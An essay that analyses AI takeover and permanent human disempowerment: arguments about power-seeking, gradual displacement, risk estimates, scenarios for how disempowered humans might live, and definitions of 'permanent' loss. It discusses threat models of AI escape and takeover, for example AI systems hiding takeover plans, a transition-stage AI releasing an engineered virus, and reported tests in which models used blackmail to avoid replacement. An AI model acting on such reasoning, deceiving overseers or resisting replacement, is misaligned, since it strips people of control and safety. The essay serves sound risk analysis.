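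Calling the loss of power unintentional is mainly a reason to expect a worse outcome. People who choose to hand over power can first try to find out whom they are handing it to, a chance that people who lose control by accident don't have. The lack of intention doesn't make the resulting future worse in itself, since the flourishing AI civilisation in case B would contain just as many good lives if it came about by accident.

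Carlsmith thinks one objection to the premise is a bad reason for optimism. The objection is that all sufficiently intelligent systems will end up with similar, good aims, perhaps because some aims are objectively right and any mind that understands them will adopt them. But a system could learn exactly what people mean by "good" without adopting it as an aim, just as a system built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win if it were made more intelligent.

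Another hope is that intelligent agents will learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but points out that strategic, intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. Relying on the self-interest of AI systems seems especially unwise when they are far more powerful than humans and have little to gain from being nice. He also mentions, but does not examine, the possibilities that the AI systems would be conscious, enjoy their existence, or partly share human values.

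The possibility of partial alignment most deserves a longer answer. The chess example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, but the AI systems that take power won't have random aims, because developers train them on human writing and reward them for behaving in ways people like. A system could absorb much of human morality but not the rule against taking over, and then build a world closer to case B than to case A. This doesn't make a takeover safe, but it makes 95% look high for a premise that Carlsmith examined only briefly.

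Thorstad lists different reasons to deny Carlsmith's premise, including person-affecting doubts about whether extinction is bad, and the possibilities that humanity's descendants would suffer or that its replacements would be wiser and more numerous. These are reasons to think a future without humanity wouldn't be catastrophic, but the premise also applies to futures in which humans survive. Someone who sees no loss in the absence of future people may still object strongly to the subjugation of existing people.

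### Does useful power lead to catastrophic power-seeking?

Thorstad concentrates on an earlier part of the argument. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, and argues that this is much weaker than what a prediction of disempowerment requires. He separates three claims that writers often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization**: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
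- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who want money don't rob banks, and very few want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts disempowerment has to show that AI systems will want power badly enough to pursue it even if that ruins humanity.

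Supporters usually try to close this gap by appealing to misalignment. They argue that if it is hard to give AI systems the right goals, many will have the wrong ones, which will lead them to seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not threaten humanity. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so highly that it outweighs this harm.

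Thorstad doesn't think the usual evidence shows misalignment on that scale. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Both were simple systems with no understanding of what anyone wanted. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. He also argues that the theorems about power-seeking don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

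The GPT-4o test is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. Dung had already answered similar evidence in the discussion of his own paper, pointing out that a sufficiently intelligent AI will understand human values and that the difficulty is getting it to share them. A well-behaved system and one secretly planning a takeover would both refuse to give everyone cancer when asked. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming at human disempowerment would have good reason to hide its plans.

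His point about degree is stronger, and Hadshar's evidence has a similar gap. She found many cases in which AI systems satisfied the literal wording of a goal but missed its purpose, including a boat-racing agent that drove in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. She found few clear cases of systems learning a different goal from the intended one, and no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". It has since grown. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which leading models used blackmail to avoid replacement, although researchers at Google DeepMind traced some apparent resistance to shutdown in other tests to unclear instructions. These results make it harder to doubt that AI systems can seek power or try to protect themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether a system would accept the permanent disempowerment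 of humanity to achieve its goals.

Thorstad's criticism is strongest against the idea of a single AI system that sets out to control everything. Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment is broader because it concerns the combined effect of all power-seeking by AI systems. Thousands of systems might each seek somewhat more money, computing power and freedom from interference than their makers intended, without any of them trying to rule the world. If they also did most of the world's work, humans could still end up with almost no power. Supporters of this version have to show that the systems' moderate demands would combine to disempower humans instead of limiting one another.

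### Losing power when no AI system seeks it

Kulveit and colleagues reach the same outcome without assuming that AI systems seek power, so Thorstad's criticism doesn't apply to their argument. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they write that the cause would be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". These functions include work, decision-making, art and companionship.

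In the economy, a company replaces a worker with an AI system because the system is cheaper or better. Its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. Waiting for a human to approve each decision slows everything down, so managers stop requiring approval. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. AI-run firms buying from each other make up a growing share of business. Investors earn more from data centres than from educating people, so the gap in ability between AI systems and people keeps widening.

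Humans could perhaps live without working by owning the AI economy, but they would depend on courts, police and legislatures to keep protecting their property long after those institutions had stopped needing human labour or taxes. Many retired people already live well without working because the law protects their savings and pensions, though they have votes and live in societies run by people who expect to grow old themselves. Even if the law kept protecting human property, AI-run firms could bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary human incomes bought very little.

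People have always had to create ideas and pass them on themselves. Harmful ideas have still spread, but an idea that destroyed everyone who held it would soon have no one left to spread it. AI systems can write songs, news and political arguments, and can serve as friends and advisers. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or hold people's attention, even if they leave people worse off. People might come to find it natural for AI systems to make the important decisions and regard those who object as cranks.

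People can resist even a dictator because the state depends on them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can carry out orders slowly, and citizens can strike. None of this works if most revenue comes from AI companies and AI systems staff the ministries and the army. Some oil-rich states already show a weaker form of this, since a government that can fund itself from oil needs less from its citizens. With AI in these roles, elections might continue for decades without giving anyone much influence over what the state does.

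These changes can reinforce one another. For example, a culture that admires AI judgement makes it easier to put AI systems in charge of ministries, which can then write rules that favour AI-run firms. The whole process, though gradual, might take only a few years, as thezvi notes.

In this scenario, people make only small deliberate choices. A company automates its accounts department, a ministry automates its planning, and a voter follows an AI adviser. Nobody chooses to permanently disempower humanity, so the result would probably still be "unintentional" in Carlsmith's sense. The mechanism doesn't involve extinction, although people could die later if they couldn't afford food or shelter and nobody with power cared.

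The argument is weaker on why nobody would intervene. Unlike a secret takeover, gradual displacement happens in public, and for much of the time people still have votes, money and AI systems that follow instructions. They could tax automation, reserve certain offices for humans, or tell their AI systems to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that any country or company doing this would fall behind its rivals. That is a serious problem, but the answer depends on humans failing to coordinate, which doesn't follow from AI doing the work better. The people with most to lose would also have years to notice what was happening.

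### How the choice of outcome changes the estimates

Published estimates of AI risk depend heavily on whether they measure loss of power or death. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from systems that humans build and 7 from systems that those AIs later build. He put the probability that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%, so he thought a takeover was about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them.

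Christiano's estimate for an irreversibly damaged future was much higher, at 46% within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This combined the 22% for takeover with 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, including dystopias and unwise commitments. His p(doom) could therefore be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" means most humans dying through takeover, most humans dying from any of these causes, takeover itself, or an irreversibly damaged future. He described the numbers as best guesses that changed from day to day.

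The philosopher William MacAskill's figures differ even more between outcomes. In 2025, responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the existential risk from AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40%. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that nobody could be more than 90% sure that a race to build superintelligence would end well, which left a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he disagreed with the book's near-certainty and had never disputed a 10% chance.

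In 2026 he put the probability that some event by 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, and the probability that some event by 2100 would substantially change the long-term value of the civilisation that began on Earth at more than 50%. An AI takeover would count towards the second figure but barely towards the first, because he expects AI systems that disempower humanity to settle other star systems anyway. He also thought it more likely than not, perhaps 80% or higher, that a disempowered human species would still exist after 2100.

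People answering the same question can have different outcomes in mind. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who work on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not make the future bad. Another counted a loss of control as disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived, which excluded any future where humans deliberately put a successor species with many of their values in charge.

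## From comfortable neglect to close confinement

The term "permanent disempowerment" says little about how people would live. It applies equally to a humanity that AI systems leave alone on Earth and to one that they keep under guard. Five questions help to tell these outcomes apart:

- **Material welfare**: do people have enough food, medical care, shelter and safety?
- **Local self-government**: do they decide how their own towns and countries run?
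- **Movement and reproduction**: can they live where they like and have the children they want?
- **Technology**: can they do research and build what they want?
- **The wider world**: do they have any say over what happens beyond their own communities?

By definition, permanently disempowered humans have no say over the wider world, but they could keep any mixture of the rest.

### Six ways to live without influence

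AI systems might take everything beyond Earth and ignore the people on it. Humans would keep their governments and economies. The AI systems would not cure human diseases or stop human wars, so people's welfare would depend on how well they looked after themselves, as it does now.

Rulers with some concern for humans might instead give them a reserve with plenty of energy and excellent medicine, and let them govern themselves inside it. This self-government could be genuine even if a superintelligence watched everything and carried out people's decisions for them. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares this to the way everything a person does happens through the laws of physics, though the person still influences their own actions. One test is whether a different vote would have led to a different result. By this test, a town that votes for a library and gets one governs itself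 if it would have got a swimming pool by voting for that instead.

In his Redwood Research notes on deaths in a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt points out that rulers who cared slightly about human lives but not about the Earth might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. The occupants might run the shelter's daily affairs, but they would have nowhere else to go, and the size of their families would depend on how much room the rulers allowed them.

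Humans could also live as conserved animals do. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one, "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Good zookeepers feed their animals well and treat their illnesses, but they also decide where the animals live and which ones breed. An AI might also change the humans it kept. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that even keen conservationists might remove deadly mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit out whatever it disliked about them.

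If the rulers saw humans as a threat, they might watch them closely, ban laboratories and hold people in places that are easy to control. Unlike a zookeeper, who has a reason to keep the animals healthy, rulers who didn't care about the people they confined would only need them to be harmless.

Finally, AI systems might scan people's brains and store the data, or keep only human DNA and a record of human culture and recreate humanity later. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which an AI sells its records of humanity to distant aliens, who run digital copies of people for their own purposes. It's doubtful whether storage counts as survival, since humanity would be extinct if nobody ever used the records.

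The table scores a typical version of each outcome. A score of 2 means people keep most of the thing in question, 1 means they keep some of it, and 0 means they keep little or none.

| Outcome | Material welfare | Local self-government | Movement and reproduction | Technology | Say over the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone and ignored | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Well-supplied, self-governing reserve | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
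| Shelter on a ruined Earth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept as conserved animals | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confined as a threat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored as data, before any revival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough judgements, and the order depends partly on what a person values. Someone who cares most about comfort would choose the reserve over being ignored, and might even choose the zoo over the shelter, while someone who cares most about freedom would make the opposite choices.

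All outcomes with survivors count as permanent disempowerment if they last, because the final column is zero throughout. Value-based definitions of existential catastrophe also barely distinguish between them, since life on one planet is a small part of what they measure. But for the survivors, moving from a prison to a pleasant reserve would change almost everything, and some forms of confinement could be worse than death.

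### Why rulers with no use for humans might treat them well

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay by Vladimir Nesov, is the best-known argument that a superintelligence's slight concern for humans would be enough to give them a comfortable life, though on a tiny share of the cosmic endowment. Nesov first considers why powerful groups treat weaker ones badly. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want cheap meat, and conquerors have often mistreated conquered people for profit. A superintelligence with fully developed technology would have no use for human labour or bodies, so it would have no practical reason to make anyone miserable.

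Nesov then argues that people now struggle to save species mainly when doing so is expensive or hard to coordinate. Keeping humans would take only a small share of the resources of AI systems that had secured their position, and these systems would already have the medicine and engineering needed to make human lives go well. How well people lived would then depend only on how much matter and energy the AI systems set aside for them.

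The AI systems would still need enough reason to look after humans. Nesov thinks that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to align them, might provide it. He compares this to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people probably wouldn't want to die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely while giving up almost nothing. If the AI systems could also stop their own values from drifting, their slight concern for humans would last indefinitely.

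Being useless has drawbacks as well as benefits, however. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to achieve anything. In chess, for example, a human working with a program beats a human alone but loses to a program alone. Even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differed more than humans do and used less energy.

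Soares makes a similar point about horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are here because some people like having them around. If humans become useless to AI systems, the systems lose both their main motive for exploiting humans and their main selfish motive for feeding them. How humans fare then depends on whether the systems care about them.

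### What it would cost to leave the Sun shining

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against a more careless form of optimism, the view that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky calculates that if it left a gap to let sunlight through to Earth, it would lose about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. That is the same share as $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't send any given stranger $77, even though he could easily afford to.

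A superintelligence could probably make far more with Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in trade for it. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that it assumes both sides go on existing and keep what they own. It doesn't show that the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking the other's land.

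Another hope is that AI systems would be content with a little energy. Yudkowsky answers that if an AI system escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. Humans would be safe through neglect only if every powerful AI system were this unambitious, or if something restrained the ones that weren't.

Yudkowsky and Nesov disagree less here than they seem to. The sunlight argument is about AI systems that don't care about humans at all, and Nesov grants that those would be deadly. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a particular cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on that condition. They mainly disagree about how likely AI systems are to want humans to survive.

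If the rulers did want the Earth's sunlight, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This figure leaves out the energy lost in producing food, but it suggests that rulers could keep everyone alive and still take nearly all of that sunlight. Rulers who cared only about keeping people alive would therefore have a reason to choose the shelter over the reserve.

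Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would mainly delay the AI systems' industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. Even preserving the Earth would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital minds might take about a trillionth. In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano gave a similar range for what AI systems would gain by killing humans. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that people already spend far more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods most of them don't believe in.

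### What "caring slightly" would have to mean

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI system with a slight concern for humans would not necessarily preserve them, even though doing so would take so few resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want some variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, an AI system that put every galaxy to the use it valued most might never choose to do it, even if it liked humans and that galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach.

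Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI system to spend a billionth of its resources on humans no matter how many resources it had. People often have this kind of concern. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

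The two kinds of concern could easily look the same today. An AI system with either kind might say that it wants humans to survive, and it would help them whenever it had no better use for the resources. The two kinds would lead to different behavior only when the system could take what humans have and use it for something it liked more. Human morality contains a strong rule against doing that to people who already exist. AI systems trained on human writing might well learn this rule, but a general fondness for humans would be poor evidence that they had.

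Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. His original 85% covered every motive for keeping humans alive. In the later discussion, he gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about human survival for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He relied more on the possibility that other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward the AI systems for keeping humans alive. He gave this about a 75% chance, provided that the systems cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. This hope depends on beings that nobody has met, so it seems a weak reason to expect a comfortable future.

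An AI system could also care enough about humans but care about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one with a small preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, even if later generations came to hate those values. Or it might move everyone's minds into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the simulation became its permanent dictator. All of these systems care about humans in some sense, but only a narrow range of ways of caring would lead to the self-governing reserve.

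Yudkowsky and Soares say that these examples aren't predictions, and the list can't show how likely such failures are. Humans' concern for other species is also confused and partial, yet those species sometimes fare tolerably. Wolves mostly need to be left alone, so the founders of a nature reserve don't need a perfect theory of what wolves want. The rulers of a reserve for humans would have to deal with people who change their minds, quarrel, and want things that would harm them. The more the rulers managed people's lives, the more it would matter exactly what the rulers cared about. Rulers who fully shared human values would avoid these mistakes, but their concern for humans would then be more than slight.

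### Why even indifferent rulers would restrict technology

Soares argues that even a completely indifferent AI system would have a reason to act against humans. They might be no match for it on their own, but having just built one superintelligence, they could build another, which could be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be much easier than building a surveillance system that could catch every hidden project, especially with clever people trying to evade it.

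Others doubted that surveillance would be so hard. One commenter pointed out that assigning several superintelligent AI police to every human would use little energy compared with what the humans' own bodies need. Christiano argued more generally that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend far less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

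If they are right, the threat of a rival AI doesn't by itself give powerful rulers much reason to prefer killing humans to controlling them. Either would take little effort, so even a slight concern for human life could lead them to choose control. But almost any ruler would have a reason to do one or the other. An AI system that cared about humans would still want to stop them from building a rival, partly because the rival might kill them. This is why the reserve scores only 1 for technology in the table, even though its rulers are kind.

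In another of Tegmark's futures, which Conn lists as "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating another. People there have robots almost as intelligent as they are, and some have merged with machines, but technological progress has stalled for good. They could otherwise run the world as they pleased, so a ban on superintelligence isn't enough to disempower humanity. Such a ban does much more harm to people who have already lost their influence, because it removes one of the few ways they might regain it.

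How much else the rulers banned would probably depend on how secure they felt. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, large data centres and people who know how to use them. A nervous ruler with poor surveillance might shut down the whole computer industry, along with much of the science behind it. A ruler that could monitor every laboratory could let people have nearly all of this technology and step in only when a project became dangerous. People might therefore have more freedom under a very powerful AI system than under one that could only just keep control.

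The same reasoning makes complete neglect look unlikely to last. If AI systems ignored humans and left human technology unrestricted, humans could eventually build their own superintelligence and try to regain their influence. The AI systems could safely ignore this only if they were so far ahead that nothing built on Earth could threaten them. Otherwise they would have to start supervising humans.

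### Surviving the transition

Nesov's argument is about AI systems that already have an overwhelming advantage and fully developed technology. He says the remaining danger of mass death lies in the transition, before they have that advantage. At that stage, humans could still harm the AI systems, and keeping humans alive would take a nontrivial share of the systems' resources.

An AI system only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about sabotage, missile attacks and rival AI projects. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that once such a system had enough robots to manage without people, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt answered that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI system which gained power slowly might only provoke a stronger response by killing people. Another commenter objected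 that coup leaders limit the violence because they want a population to rule, which an AI system wouldn't need. That is a fair objection to the comparison with coups, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about provoking resistance.

Competition between AI systems could be just as dangerous. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster makes almost no difference to what AI systems as a whole can eventually gain, but it could decide which of them wins a war. Each side might prefer humans to survive but still strip the land they live on to avoid falling behind.

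AI systems might also be impatient. If a month's delay mattered a lot to them, a slight concern for humans might not be enough to make them slow down. Greenblatt put the chance that slight concern would fail at about 20%, counting impatience, competition between AI systems, and the possibility that they would never act on such a minor priority. He added that most impatient AI systems would be less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they succeeded.

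When a reader raised the problem of impatience, Nesov replied that the AI systems could digitise people and rebuild them later. An especially stingy superintelligence could instead restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems playing the parts of the first human society. He acknowledged that this would kill everyone now alive but said it would preserve the future of humanity. Even with this large concession, his argument may give some reason to expect comfortable humans in the distant future, but it reassures people alive today much less.

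Nesov also thinks the transition could be long. The first AI systems able to do research without human help might decide that building a superintelligence was too risky for them as well and try to stop anyone from doing it, which could delay superintelligence by decades. A commenter found this unlikely because nothing guarantees that AI systems would want to protect their present values from more intelligent successors. A delay would give humans more time to bargain for a reserve instead of a cage, but it would also leave more time for either side to start a war.

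## Why permanence decides whether disempowerment counts

If AI systems ruled the world for fifty years and then lost power, two generations would have grown up without any say in its affairs. Few writers on existential risk would call that an existential catastrophe. Many of them would use the term if AI rule never ended, even if daily life under it was exactly the same. The argument for treating the two cases so differently has three premises:

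1. Most of the value at stake lies in the long-term future.
2. If humans regain their influence, most of that future is still available to them.
3. If they never regain it, most of that future is lost.

### Parfit's two wars

Bostrom supports the claim about the long-term future with simple arithmetic. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length in the future, more than a million for each person alive today. By comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show up on a graph of world population.

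He also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit said that most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and could last a billion years, and the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild it.

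In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison, with a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one, as did 19% in an American sample. These shares rose to 50% and 39% when participants were reminded that survivors could recover and have a long future, and to 77% and 67% when they were told that this future would be long and far better than the present. Many people evidently accept Parfit's ranking once they believe there is a great future to lose. The experiment can't show whether they are right, and it didn't include an outcome in which humans survive without influence.

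In Parfit's argument, the survivors matter so much because of what their descendants could do. By that reasoning, the descendants of 80 million free survivors of a war might accomplish more than those of 8 billion people under permanent AI rule. But if the people under AI rule are comfortable, they could also have descendants on Earth for a billion years. All 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate could still be lived, whereas extinction would prevent them all.

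Parfit's case against extinction therefore works even if humans never leave the Earth, but the case against comfortable disempowerment needs a further premise. One option is to count what humans could have done in space. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would be only one part in 10¹⁶ of that. The other option is to treat self-government as enormously valuable in itself.

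The argument also has little force for someone who cares mainly about people already alive. For a person who is forty when AI systems take over, AI rule that lasts a century is hardly better than AI rule that lasts forever.

### What has to be permanent

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A "trans-generational" harm affects humanity for numerous generations, while a "pan-generational" harm affects all, or almost all, future generations. Severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An existential risk has to be both pan-generational and crushing. Five hundred years of AI rule followed by a full recovery would be trans-generational, so it wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, however cruel the rule was.

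This scheme fits people in close confinement better than it fits the comfortable people of 2300, whose quality of life may not have fallen. Their disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe only under Bostrom's other wording, which refers to a permanent and drastic failure to realise humanity's potential.

Strictly, the loss of value has to be permanent, and it could be permanent even if AI rule ended. AI systems could rule for a century and then break down, leaving behind self-copying machines that kept spreading through other star systems and using up all the resources they reached. Humans would regain their influence but have far fewer resources left to use.

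Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a totalitarian government with inescapable surveillance that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and kills everyone. They want to call the start of the regime the existential catastrophe, because after that it is only a matter of time before something wipes out humanity. The regime is very short compared with a billion years, but humans never get the rest of their future back.

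A permanent loss can also be too small to count as an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that causes such a loss but leaves most of the future's value intact.

### A brief loss as large as extinction

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the word "permanent", and Greaves notes that Ord intends the same condition although his short definition omits it. Definitions based on expected value don't require permanence unless someone adds it, since a loss can be enormous because it is extremely intense or because it lasts a very long time.

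Greaves shows this with an example she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than the total number expected to live from 2200 onwards, and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, their suffering reduces expected value as much as human extinction would, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under a definition that mentions only expected value.

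Greaves excludes the case for a practical reason and doesn't claim that this answer is wrong in principle. She considers the case unrealistic, since the disasters that people worry about would all reduce the value of the future for as long as humanity could have existed. Adding permanence to the definition directs attention to those disasters. She ends up preferring a definition that requires the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

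"Permanent" still needs a definition, because in one sense the sadist's damage lasts forever. Suppose the future from 2200 onwards is worth 100 and the torture is worth −100, and ignore everything else before 2200. Counting from the 2020s, the total is 0, and no later event can change the fact that the sadist made the world worse by 100. Greaves suggests counting only the value from a given date onwards and calling a loss permanent if it is large whichever date one chooses. From 2200 onwards, the future is worth 100 with or without the sadist, so this loss isn't permanent. In case A, where AI systems fill the galaxies with worthless factories, the future is nearly worthless from any starting date, so the loss is permanent.

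Taken literally, "whichever date" is too strict. A regime could hold power for 99% of humanity's possible history and still fail the test, because the short future after its fall would be intact. Bostrom's "all, or almost all" avoids this problem but doesn't specify how much counts as "almost all".

Greaves is probably right that permanence identifies the important cases, but her example may become less far-fetched. Nobody today could create that many people, though AI rulers who could run minds on computers might be able to. If they did it for ten years before losing power, a definition that required permanence would exclude one of the worst events in history. Still, the disaster would be mainly the suffering, and the temporary loss of human influence would be a small part of it.

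### Does permanent mean impossible to undo?

In another of Greaves's examples, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humans go extinct, but there is about a 1% chance in total that someone will overthrow it. If the chance were 1% every year, the regime's eventual fall would be almost certain.

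If a loss counted as permanent only when nobody could possibly undo it, this takeover wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, even though people would have almost as much reason to prevent it as to prevent an irreversible one.

The example also shows that humanity's potential can't be the value of the best future still possible. Expected value is a more sensible measure. Suppose the best free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship is worth 0. After the takeover, rebels might still win and build that free future, so judged by the best possible future, the takeover has destroyed no potential. But if a free future was certain before the takeover, expected value falls from 100 to 1.

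This is a better objection than the earlier one about quantum fluctuations bringing back an extinct humanity. Someone could dismiss a fluctuation as too fanciful to count, but a revolution with a 1% chance of success is unlikely but realistic. Greaves adds that any line between real and fanciful possibilities would have to depend on their probability, which leads back to something like expected value.

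The rulers themselves could also choose a better future if they wanted to. Carlsmith notes that very good futures remain "open" to totalitarian regimes or AI systems in this sense, just as he is free to jump out of a window but isn't going to. If we judge potential by what rulers could choose, a takeover by more capable superintelligent AI systems would perversely seem to leave humanity with more potential, because those systems could create better futures.

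Medicine has terms for this distinction. According to *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, circulation has stopped irreversibly if no available technology could restore it, and permanently if it won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. In these terms, if AI rulers could give humans their influence back but never will, and humans can't take it back, the disempowerment is permanent but not irreversible, and the value of the future is the same as if it were irreversible.

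Official definitions of losing control over AI also tend to describe poor prospects of regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, refers to AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that control is gone for good. The Singapore wording is stronger but still allows for recovery, since people can lack a clear path today and find one later. Ord, in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, explicitly includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains.

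*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues for a stricter use of "permanent". Whether disempowerment is permanent depends on what eventually happens, and a low estimated chance of recovery describes people's uncertainty about that. If the rebels in Greaves's example succeed, the disempowerment was never permanent, even if it was reasonable to expect that it would be.

Both uses of "permanent" are defensible because they suit different purposes. People deciding how much to sacrifice to prevent a takeover can only go by the probability that it will last. It would be odd for a historian writing after a revolution had overthrown the regime to call it permanent.

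Expected-value definitions can cover both endings. If the rebels win, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call their victory an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. If the regime instead removes the last chance of escape, they would count a second existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost most of its remaining expected value. On the numbers above, the takeover reduces expected value by 99 and the loss of that last chance reduces it by only 1. Both count as existential catastrophes because each loss is measured as a fraction of the value that was left, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much value an event destroyed.

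### When the catastrophe happens

People could live under a permanent regime without knowing it. In "Secret lock-in", another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. They can't, because powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this.

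Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that the regime is permanent, which would make the future worth 0, and a 95% chance that they will overthrow it and have a future worth 100. Given what they know, the expected value is 95. If they then discover that the regime is permanent, it drops to 0. Anyone who compared only the expected values before and after the discovery would conclude that the discovery was an existential catastrophe.

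Greaves prefers to say that the takeover caused the loss and the discovery revealed it. She separates the two with counterfactual imaging, which starts from what people believed before the discovery and changes only what the discovery could cause. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 5%, and in the other 95% of cases the evidence is misleading. The expected value is still 95, so the discovery caused no loss.

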